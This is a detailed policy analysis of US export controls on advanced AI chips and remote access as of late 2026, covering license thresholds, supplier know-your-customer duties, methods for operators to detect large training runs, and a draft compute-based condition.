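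The limit on training runs ended with the program. A French cloud company can now rent chips in India to an Indian customer for a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a run that paragraph 7 would have barred. The customer can send the finished weights to Singapore without a license under ECCN 4E091. BIS did not replace either control with one that covers all customers or all large models.

### The new license requirement

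The main replacement is in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A supplier needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The requirement applies in every country, including close allies such as Germany and Japan. BIS uses the headquarters test to identify these companies.

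Suppose the Polish company in Warsaw has 8,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a firm in Beijing. The 800 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million, so the company's next order of chips needs a license. The requirement depends on the data center that receives the chips, so it seems to apply even if the new ones are for a Polish hospital.

The threshold is small for a data center. In hardware, it works out as follows:

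1. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so 12 million TPP is about 758 H100s.
2. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a cabinet of 72 newer chips. Each performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second on dense matrices, which gives a TPP of about 40,000.
3. One cabinet therefore has a TPP of about 2.88 million. Four cabinets come to 11.52 million, just below the threshold, and a fifth takes the total to 14.4 million.

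Servers holding 758 H100s would draw about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS told sellers in May 2025 to scrutinize data centers more closely. Running at 40 percent of full speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS was therefore restricting Chinese companies' access to computing power even at scales well below those of the training runs in paragraph 7.

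In January 2025, BIS had let companies in the middle group import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. That allowance reset each January and counted the chips a company received, so a buyer could accumulate more than 80 million TPP in three years. Restricted-country companies could not use it. The new threshold is about 45 percent of the yearly allowance. It counts the computing power that restricted-country companies can use through a data center, and it does not grow with time. A Beijing firm could rent 750 H100s in Warsaw for five years without triggering the requirement, but renting 800 for a month would trigger it.

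Law firms describe the total differently, which leaves unclear whether it is counted per customer or across customers. Katten and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refer to computing power for "a" restricted-country company, while Holland & Knight refers to "entities". If the Polish company rented 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms, each would have about 6.3 million TPP, and together they would have 12.7 million. A cautious operator would use the combined figure.

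An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between buildings that work together. BIS counts "linked data centers" together, which Holland & Knight describes as separate sites connected to operate as one pool of computing power. Katten adds that the link can be digital, as when sites share resources, balance work or copy data as a unified whole. Cloud companies often copy data between cities in case of fires or power cuts, so many would have to work out whether their ordinary networks make their sites linked.

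The requirement also covers indirect customers. In the rule's preamble, BIS included customers who are training models for a restricted-country company, taking part in such training, or "providing SI models to" one. A Singapore start-up with no Chinese owners could therefore trigger the requirement by renting 1,000 H100s in Warsaw to train a model for a company in Shanghai.

The third category is much wider than the other two. If the start-up trained its own model and sold access to customers in 50 countries, a single Chinese subscriber might put it in that category. BIS's wording is unclear on whether all 1,000 chips would then count toward the 12 million TPP, or only the part of their work done for the Chinese subscriber. Counting only that part would require records of what each chip was doing and for whom.

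Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that BIS will review license applications above the threshold case by case. A Chinese company that bought the same chips for its own data center in Warsaw would face a presumption of denial, so it would have a better chance of renting a large cluster abroad than of owning one.

### Chips that have already arrived

The requirement can also apply after delivery. Suppose the Polish company buys its chips in December 2026 and has no large Chinese customers, but in June 2027 a Beijing firm asks to rent 1,000 H100s. According to National Law Review, an owner or operator needs BIS's authorization before it starts using chips this way, even if they are already installed. BIS can regulate such a change because a new use counts as a transfer.

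BIS would have lost leverage over a Data Center VEU operator with each delivery. Under section 744.24, the restriction stays with the chips, but BIS would still find it hard to enforce against a company in Warsaw and might have to threaten to cut off the company's future supplies.

A supplier that ships chips without a license must also tell the recipient, here the Polish company, that a later change to the restricted use needs BIS's authorization and that the recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. An operator therefore couldn't easily claim that it didn't know about the rule.

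BIS gave operators that were already above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or face restrictions on future exports. Shipments in transit on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

Suppliers also cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into another product. Under the EAR's *de minimis* rule, a foreign product can be exempt from American controls if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Holland & Knight reports that suppliers cannot rely on this rule for advanced chips if they have reason to know that the finished product will go to a restricted use. In that case, a server assembled in Taiwan is subject to the same requirement as one assembled in the United States.

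### What a supplier has to find out

Suppliers rarely know who rents the chips they sell. In a note to section 744.24, BIS requires them to get enough information from a foreign data center about its know-your-customer checks, and to be able to show it to officials. This must include whether restricted-country persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers.

If the data center cannot or will not provide this, Holland & Knight and Katten say that BIS will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use. National Law Review describes the refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. A supplier might resolve a red flag with other evidence, such as a public statement that the data center serves only the Polish government, but a presumption sounds harder to overcome. Either way, a supplier that ships without an answer takes a serious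 risk, so the Polish company will probably have to answer questions about its customers to buy chips.

The October 2024 rule required operators to give the government a list of their customers. Operators now have to give information to a commercial supplier, which may also sell to their competitors. The supplier may not need customers' names, and an operator might satisfy it by describing its checks and certifying their results.

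Suppliers have to ask about control as well as ownership, which Holland & Knight thinks widens the usual meaning of an ultimate parent. In the earlier example, a Chinese fund holds 30 percent of a Singaporean company and the founder holds the rest. The operator must find out about the fund and tell its supplier. Whether a license is required is less clear, because that depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If the fund can appoint most of the directors, the operator would be wise to treat the customer as Chinese. If the fund only receives dividends, the customer probably counts as Singaporean.

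### An exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 exempts computing power that a data center provides exclusively for "commercial recommender systems". BIS defines these as tools designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, based on users' behavior, past purchases or the features of the items. The Vanguard USA gives online retailers and social media companies as examples of users. Using the exception also requires filing an online report.

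A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Warsaw to recommend shoes to its shoppers without triggering the requirement, but renting them to train a chatbot would trigger it. BIS has made this obligation depend on what a customer does with the chips, though only for restricted-country companies, since other customers do not need the exception.

The word "exclusively" could make the exception hard to use and hard to check. Many retailers could use one general language model both to write product descriptions and to rank search results. That model was not designed only for recommendations, so it would probably not qualify. A retailer could also train a recommender on the rented chips during the day and another model at night. An operator that sees only how many chips are busy could not tell the difference, so it would have to rely on the customer's word or monitor the customer's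 work.

### Five more countries, and the UAE

BIS also restored the license requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which it had been enforcing all along. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it thought had "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Unlike section 744.24, this requirement applies regardless of who the data center's customers are, so a Malaysian company that serves only Malaysian hospitals now needs a license.

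American companies can still build in these countries without one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the exclusion covers recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the exporter reports the shipments, but Katten says the recipient must report them. Reports are due monthly, and Gayed gives the first deadline as 1 December 2026, twelve days after the rule took effect.

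For a new order of 8,000 H100s, the changes look like this:

| Buyer | What BIS enforced before | What BIS requires now |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Warsaw without large Chinese customers | No license | No license, but the supplier must ask about its customers |
| Polish company that rents 800 H100s to a Beijing firm | No license | A license |
| Malaysian company in Johor | No license | A license |
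| American company's data center in Johor | No license | No license, but monthly reports |
| Omani company in Muscat | A license | A license |

The American company has an advantage only under the country requirement. If its data center in Johor gave Chinese firms more than 12 million TPP, it would need a license under section 744.24 like anyone else.

BIS could add more countries later. The Commerce Department said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and mentioned import restrictions and the Entity List as possible responses. Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

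Holland & Knight lists the UAE as a sixth destination, with an exception for transactions that involve only entities approved in advance. Katten, Morrison Foerster and National Law Review list only five. The difference probably comes from the July 2026 rule that exempted named recipients in the UAE and moved the country out of group D:4. Restoring the requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 would therefore not have covered the UAE, and BIS would have had to write a separate requirement to keep the July arrangement. If so, the November rule moved that arrangement to a new place in the EAR without changing who was approved.

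### Did the restriction already exist?

BIS also reinterpreted an older control. Since 2023, section 744.23 has required a license for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. Many companies read this as covering only chips sold to such an entity. In November 2026, BIS wrote that the control "has never been limited" to such sales and also covers chips supplied on such an entity's behalf. These include chips that a Chinese company pays for through someone else, and chips in a data center where a Chinese company uses more than 50 percent of the computing power over the internet.

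Staying below 12 million TPP is therefore not always enough. A data center with 600 H100s has about 9.5 million TPP. If it rents 400 of them to a Beijing firm, that firm is the main user of the computing power and the older control applies. In the Polish company's larger data center, the firm's 800 chips are 10 percent of the total, so only section 744.24 applies.

BIS advised companies that had, on this reading, broken the older control to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocked the idea that a restriction most companies had never noticed had been in force for three years. BIS's own record supports the criticism. BIS raised the problem of rentals in October 2023, but addressed it in January 2025 through controls on model weights and in May 2025 only with a warning. WilmerHale quotes older BIS advice that providing computing power "would not be subject to the EAR", and doubts that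 the law lets BIS regulate such services.

A company that relied on the older advice could reasonably argue that it had no reason to know it was breaking a rule. BIS could reply that none of those documents concerned a data center that worked mainly for one Chinese company, but it could easily have said so in 2023.

### Tighter or looser?

Early readers disagreed about whether the rule loosened or tightened controls. Gayed called it "one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy", while the title in Legal 500 presents it as a second version of the AI Diffusion Rule. They were using different baselines. The November rule is much looser than the January 2025 text, which BIS never enforced, but stricter than what companies had actually faced since May 2025. Both might exaggerate, since Gayed had an interest in good news about Nvidia and law firms earn fees by helping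 clients with new rules.

For an operator, the differences from Data Center VEU are large:

| | Data Center VEU, as of January 2025 | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Operators that applied for approval | Suppliers of chips and the companies that hold them, worldwide |
| Customers that matter most | For covered training runs, those based outside the favored countries | Restricted-country companies, and others working for them |
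| What someone checks | Buildings, networks, staff, owners and chip counts | Who owns and controls the customers |
| Training runs | None of 10²⁶ operations or more in some places, or for some customers | No limit on size |
| What the operator gains | Chips without individual licenses | No additional license requirement |

BIS can now reach many more operators because companies cannot opt out of section 744.24, whereas Data Center VEU bound only those that had asked for approval. Banks are affected too, since Katten advises anyone who finances a data center abroad to review its customers.

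BIS now reaches more operators but requires much less of each one. A company does not have to pass a FedRAMP assessment, vet its engineers or count its chips twice a year to stay outside section 744.24. A poorly secured Polish data center with no Chinese customers would meet the new requirement, but even a very secure one would need a license if it had a large Chinese customer. BIS could still ask about security when it reviews a license application.

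The Polish company has a clear reason to cooperate, because it can keep buying without a license if it turns away large Chinese customers or keeps their rentals below the threshold. The Omani company lacks that incentive because it needs a license for Oman whoever its customers are. Good records might help each application but would not earn it a standing approval.

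## What can a data-center operator know about a training run?

Since November 2026, a supplier of advanced chips has had to find out who rents computing power from the data centers it supplies. An operator can identify its customers without knowing what they compute. A rule on training runs would require more than customers' identities, because someone has to notice a large run before anyone can report it, test the model or stop the work.

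How much an operator would notice depends on its business. Some operators train their own models, some rent out chips, and some only rent out space to companies that bring their own chips.

### Developers, cloud providers and landlords

If the Omani company trains a model on its own 8,000 H100s, it will know how large the run is, because its engineers choose the design, collect the data and set a compute budget before they start. Officials in Washington would know little beyond what the company tells them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn that a developer with its own data centers has a reason to hide a run. They suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections in those cases. They see a similar risk when a cloud company has close financial ties to a developer, as Microsoft has with OpenAI,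 since both gain from fast progress.

A cloud provider knows much less about the work on its machines. Heim and colleagues drew on interviews with six providers, and on providers' privacy policies, to list what these companies can see:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
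| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, data traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No, by design | Does not apply |

The provider knows most reliably how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. It would know, for example, that a start-up in Singapore had rented 2,000 chips on a fast shared network from March to August. The fast network would suggest that the start-up was training a large model, since chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly. But the provider would not know whether the model was a chatbot or a weather model. If the start-up rented whole servers and installed all the software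 itself, the provider might see little beyond the network traffic and the power supply.

A landlord usually sees the least. It provides the building, electricity and cooling, while the tenant owns the servers and deals with their users. The landlord can count racks, read the electricity meter and keep a list of visitors. The 2026 law-firm overview on Mondaq that described the Gulf deals also advises landlords to find out which chips their tenants keep in the building, who owns and uses them, and for what purposes. It says landlords may once have assumed that export controls weren't a serious concern for them. A landlord could learn a good deal about the chips and their owner from the lease and a walk past the racks, but it would have to take the tenant's word for what the chips are used for.

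### From chips and hours to training compute

An operator that knows how many chips a customer used, and for how long, can estimate the largest run the customer could have done:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × time

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations it can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilization is the share of that rate it achieves in practice, which is below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If the Omani company's 8,000 H100s run for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, they perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold in the January 2025 rule.

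An operator can also start from TPP. Dividing it by the length in bits of the numbers the chips work on gives their speed. For the 12 million TPP that triggers the November 2026 license requirement, the calculation is:

1. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, and 12 million ÷ 16 is 750,000. TPP counts operations in trillions, so the chips perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at peak.
2. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 133 million seconds.
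3. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the run takes about 4.2 years.

Some developers use shorter numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of Inflection AI, which trained a large language model with 8-bit numbers. The same chips perform twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so the training time at peak speed falls to 2.1 years.

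A limit on rented capacity therefore works very differently from a limit on a run. The table compares three rentals of H100s at 40 percent utilization:

| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Training compute | Does it trigger the November 2026 requirement? | Does it reach 10²⁶ operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing firm, 800 chips for a month | 12.7 million | 8 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Beijing firm, 750 chips for five years | 11.9 million | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
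| Indian company, 100,000 chips for a month | 1.6 billion | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes |

The first rental triggers the requirement although it provides less than 1 percent of the compute for a covered run. The Indian company could finish such a run in a month without triggering anything. An operator can follow the November rule without adding up a customer's hours, but would need that total to follow a rule based on training runs.

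The operator could also use chip-hours to identify customers it could ignore. An H100 running continuously and using only 8-bit numbers would need about 14 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. A customer that used fewer chip-hours than that cannot have finished such a run on the operator's machines. The Omani company's 8,000 chips provide about 70 million chip-hours a year, so no more than five customers could reach that figure in a year. The company could ignore the hospital group and the software firms.

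Heim and colleagues describe two ways a provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done. It can take the chips and hours from its billing records and assume a utilization rate, or it can measure activity directly through counters on the chips, data traffic or power use. Direct measurement is more accurate because billed hours include time when the chips sat idle. Both methods give only an upper limit on the size of any one run, since the customer may have divided its hours among several smaller runs.

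The assumed utilization can change the estimate substantially, and so can an arithmetic error. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 percent utilization, to reach 10²⁶ operations. By the formula, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10²⁶. An operator that relied on the published figure could overlook a run on 45,000 chips, which would exceed 10²⁶ operations under the same assumptions.

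### Proposals to make providers overseers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government adapt banking's know-your-customer rules for compute providers. A provider would have to check the identity, directors and ultimate owners of any customer whose total compute passed a threshold. It would also keep records and report customers that matched a government description of high risk. Egan and Heim chose total compute because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations. A customer can add to its order later, so the provider would have to keep a running total and begin its checks before the customer reached the threshold.

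Most of the checks on their list concern who the customer is. To learn how the chips are used, they suggested asking the customer for a general description and watching for signs that it was wrong, such as a usage pattern typical of training when the customer claimed to be running a finished model. They acknowledged that providers would have difficulty verifying customers' statements.

Heim and colleagues went further the next year and gave providers four jobs: protecting customers' models, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those that break the rules. They thought providers could probably recognize large training runs and estimate their compute. Checking which data a customer had used, or whether it had run a particular safety test, was not possible without seeing its code and data. Under their procedure, the provider would:

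- list the clusters it offers that are large enough to train the most advanced models;
- collect examples of known kinds of work on those clusters;
- ask customers to declare what they plan to do;
- compare each declaration with the pattern of use, and investigate doubtful cases.

The US government proposed a narrower version on 29 January 2024 (Akin Gump, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*). American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), report transactions that could result in a foreign customer training a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The rule would also have covered foreign resellers of American services, so the Omani company would have had duties only if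 it resold an American provider's computing power.

The proposal (BIS 2024) did not say how large a "large AI model" was. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* says the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical definition and publish it in the Federal Register. BIS took comments until 29 April 2024. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks in their comment, but advised BIS to persuade allies to adopt similar rules before bringing in the provisions on monitoring AI models. Heim and colleagues worried that customers would move their work to countries with less oversight.

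For domestic runs, the government relied on developers, whom Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The order also required companies to report clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation on reporting large runs and clusters. A cluster at the order's limit would contain about 101,000 H100s, or 133 times the 12 million TPP threshold, and could finish a 10²⁶-operation run in 29 days at 40 percent utilization. A cluster half as large would need 58 days, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster. The government rescinded the order in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

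### Telling training from other work

A customer with 100,000 chips may be training a model or running a finished one for millions of users (inference), and the two kinds of work leave different traces. In training, the chips repeatedly run data through the model, calculate how to change its weights, exchange their results and update the weights. In inference, the weights stay the same.

Researchers had some success with these traces before 2024. Heim and colleagues cite software, trained on more than 3,000 recorded jobs, that could distinguish AI work on ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They doubted it would do as well in a commercial data center, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

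Rahman and Tajdari tested a method that a cloud provider could use without new equipment. Nvidia's chips already report power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings, and the researchers recorded nine of these every second without looking at code or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, their software separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training.

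At that rate, the Omani company would get about 30 false alarms from 1,000 inference jobs. It would get far fewer if it checked only the few customers with enough chip-hours for a covered run. Deliberate disguise is harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of evasion and tested the software on kinds it had not seen. In the hardest cases, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

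The method also assumes that nobody has altered the readings. A cloud customer controls its own programs but usually not the machine underneath, so the provider can trust the chip's readings. An operator hiding its own run controls the machine as well, and Rahman and Tajdari say its chips would need protection against tampering before an outsider could rely on their readings.

An inspector could avoid that problem with a separate sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings. They then tried four ways of making training look like inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. An improved detector caught three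 of them at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth in 48 to 88 percent of recordings, and in at least 98 percent after the researchers added a rule designed to detect it. The results are strong but come from a single chip, and an inspector would need to get inside the building to attach the probe.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whether one power meter for a whole facility would be enough to detect training. The chips in a large training run alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The paper's model of inference has no such regular rhythm. In simulations of a facility that claimed to be doing inference, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute samples.

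A day contains 288 such samples, so an honest facility would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the samples and raised an alarm only when the evidence built up, which cut false alarms to roughly one per thousand days. Even against the most effective disguise they tried, they caught 87 percent of runs within a day. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93 percent more compute.

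This method would suit a landlord, who supplies the electricity and would not have to touch the tenant's machines. The landlord would need a meter that takes at least two readings a second, far more often than billing requires. However, the researchers had no measurements from a real facility, and other regular work, such as running a finished model on a large batch of documents, could be mistaken for training. They also say the method does not show how large a run is, so a landlord could learn that a tenant was training something but not whether the run was near 10²⁶ operations.

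For an operator training its own model, officials might want evidence that survives after the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory. The developer would keep records showing how the run had produced those weights, and an inspector could later check the saved copies against the records. Officials would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a large cluster unnoticed. The scheme would need new software built into the chips and answers to several open technical problems.

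*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, using tools such as workload certificates produced by the hardware, taps on data-center networks, physical sensors and whistleblower programs. Kimpson and colleagues point out that many such tools require trust in the operator's hardware or staff, so they prefer an outside meter.

### Runs that no operator sees whole

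A developer could also start a run with one provider and continue it with another, so that neither sees enough compute to report. Banks call a similar problem structuring. Egan and Heim describe how American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their money between accounts and days.

Heim and colleagues thought a well-chosen threshold would make it difficult to avoid detection by splitting a run among providers. If regulators set the threshold slightly above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to divide its run among more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips to take part. The argument is convincing for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but a developer planning 1.5 × 10²⁶ would need only two providers.

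Egan and Heim also recommended that providers monitor the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer that rents 50,000 H100s for two weeks at 40 percent utilization performs only about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, but at the speed of a much larger run, so the provider could ask where the rest of the training will take place. Providers could share information about such customers if competition law allowed it, and Egan and Heim wanted the government to publish guidance on what providers may share.

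*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that better methods of training across distant sites could weaken thresholds further. If a developer could train a dangerous model on many small clusters, each below the size that governments monitor, governments would have to monitor smaller clusters, which would be harder and more intrusive.

Resellers can hide customers even within one data center. If the Omani company rents 4,000 chips to a reseller, the company's records show one large customer. The reseller may be serving forty small firms, all far below the threshold, or a single developer that also rents elsewhere. Egan and Heim suggested that providers investigate these indirect customers where relevant. The operator would then depend on the reseller's records, which may be worse than its own.

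Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide which computation belongs to a training run. A model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. Suppose a company trains a model on text with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses another 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, four-fifths of them to produce attempts. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. An operator that counted only the work that looked like training would get 8 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the run was below the threshold.

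The 2026 studies offer little help with this. Rahman and Tajdari's data has no separate category for reinforcement learning, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only forms of fine-tuning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a broader problem. Developers can increasingly improve a model's results by using more compute when it answers, so the distinction between training and inference may become a poor basis for legal rules.

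### Confidentiality and inspection

An operator could settle many of these doubts by reading its customers' code. Heim and colleagues consider this unacceptable, because providers generally promise not to access customers' data unless they must do so to keep the machines running or comply with the law. Some also offer "confidential computing", which uses features of the chips to prevent the provider from reading a customer's work. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives customer privacy as a reason to regulate by compute, since a provider can measure compute without learning a model's design or data, while testing a model's capabilities may require access to the model.

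Confidential computing might also let a customer prove one fact about a training run, such as how much compute it took, while keeping everything else secret. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

Customers may object more strongly if the information goes to a foreign government. For close allies, Heim and colleagues suggested that providers report to the customer's own government, which could share some of the information with the US government. An Indian company renting chips in Japan might accept a report to the Indian government more readily than one to BIS. But this would require an agreement with each government, and India would have to want the reports.

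BIS would still have to check what operators told it about training, and its inspectors would need to read usage logs, compare them with power records and question engineers. BIS's rules do not show whether it has enough people for this. The chip industry had raised the same question about the AI Diffusion Rule, and Heim and colleagues expected the government to need more people to oversee compute providers.

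Banking gives some idea of the effort supervision would take. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury office that enforces know-your-customer rules on American banks, had $229 million and funding for 350 staff in the 2024 federal budget, according to Egan and Heim. BIS would have far fewer companies to supervise, though their records would be more technical. Egan and Heim also write that few banks filed the reports the law required for more than a decade after 1972, before anyone enforced the rules. The number rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

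## Which obligations could be rewritten without reference to nationality?

If an operator can estimate how much computing a customer has done, BIS could in principle attach conditions to the size of a training run instead of the customer's country. Some obligations in the October 2024 and January 2025 rules would need no change, but others exist to keep particular countries out and would make no sense without reference to those countries.

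### Sorting the obligations

One test is to delete every country and headquarters criterion from an obligation and see whether it still serves its purpose. A requirement to patrol the building would, but a ban on advanced chips from Chinese manufacturers would not, because without the word "Chinese" it bans all advanced chips.

The limit on training runs in paragraph 7 of the January 2025 standard could be only partly rewritten. Without its references to countries, it would forbid every covered run. The threshold would still work, but BIS would need another way to decide which runs to allow.

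| Obligation | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security of buildings and networks | Already neutral | Guards and access controls protect chips from any thief |
| Usage logs and five-year records | Already neutral | The operator logs every customer's use |
| Dedicated storage and data-rate limits for model weights | Already neutral | They protect covered weights whoever trained them |
| Reports of theft, loss or tampering | Already neutral | The duty depends on what happened to the chips |
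| Chip counts, outside audits and US inspections | Already neutral | They cover the whole facility, whoever rents it |
| Ban on supporting human rights abuses | Already neutral | It depends on what the customer does |
| Limit on training runs | Neutral mechanism, national trigger | The threshold counts operations, but location and headquarters decide the outcome |
| Limits on where to store weights | Neutral mechanism, national trigger | Any building could meet the security standard, but in the middle group its owner or operator had to come from a favored country |
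| Customer screening | Neutral mechanism, national trigger | An operator can check anyone's identity, but only some nationalities face refusal |
| Reports on customers' computing use | Neutral mechanism, national trigger | Anyone's use can go in a report, but the suggested limits on use applied only to "entities or countries of concern" |
| Staff vetting | Neutral mechanism, national trigger | Everyone with unescorted access goes through it, but past work for a restricted country's government leads to exclusion |
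| Limits on foreign ownership and influence | National by purpose | They keep restricted countries from controlling the operator |
| Limits on Chinese equipment | National by purpose | They remove dependence on one country's suppliers |
| Ban on military ties | National by purpose | It is aimed at rival armed forces, and a ban on every army would include allied ones |
| Limits on chips in each country | National by purpose | They keep most computing power in favored countries |

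The placement of the reports is debatable, because the October 2024 version covered every customer, and only the suggested limits on use depended on nationality.

Part of the ownership rule could also drop its reference to nationality. BIS wanted operators to report investors from restricted countries, with an exemption only for tiny stakes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a state law on the largest AI models, requires large developers to list their owners regardless of nationality. Privately held developers must list owners of 5 percent or more, but publicly traded ones must list only owners of 50 percent or more, so their lists will usually be empty. BIS could apply the 5 percent rule to operators, but the decision about which owners to reject would still depend on their country.

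"Neutral" here describes how a rule treats customers. FedRAMP High is still an American standard. In both versions, only operators that wanted the authorization had to meet the conditions.

### Duties in existing laws

BIS would not have to invent the duties for a neutral training rule, because several laws already attach duties to models above a compute threshold:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
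|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Main evidence of safeguards | Model tests and risk assessments | Published safety framework | Published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Status in early December 2026 | Duties have applied since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

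The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates and reporting deadlines for the two states. It adds that Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027, will require independent audits. In the EU, a model above 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing the model will pass that threshold.

These laws all apply based on territory rather than the developer's nationality. The EU's covers models on the EU market, and New York's covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) confirms that headquarters alone does not decide who is covered. An Emirati developer that trains in Japan and sells only in the Gulf could fall outside all of these laws, but a condition on the data-center operator in Japan would reach it.

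California and New York use the same 10²⁶ threshold and reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some definitions in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) appear word for word in New York's law. A developer that has prepared for one state's law would therefore find much of the other's familiar.

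In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, however, that the main federal attempts to override these laws have not been statutes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants stricter state laws to survive.

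The new version of the bill may also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Because the bill could still change and Congress might override the state law, BIS would be safer writing the duties into its own condition than referring to that law.

### A draft condition

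Assuming BIS has the legal power to impose it, a neutral replacement for paragraph 7 could read as follows:

1. This condition applies when anyone uses the operator's chips for any part of training a model that will take more than 10²⁶ operations in total. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and work on other operators' machines. The condition covers every customer and the operator's own models.
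2. Before a customer uses enough chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, it must state in writing whether it is training such a model. If so, it must give the planned total, name its other suppliers of computing power, and say who will control the weights.
3. Before a covered run starts, the developer must give the operator its published safety framework, its plan for protecting the weights, and an independent assessor's statement that it follows both. Within 30 days after the run, it must supply a summary of its tests for dangerous capabilities.
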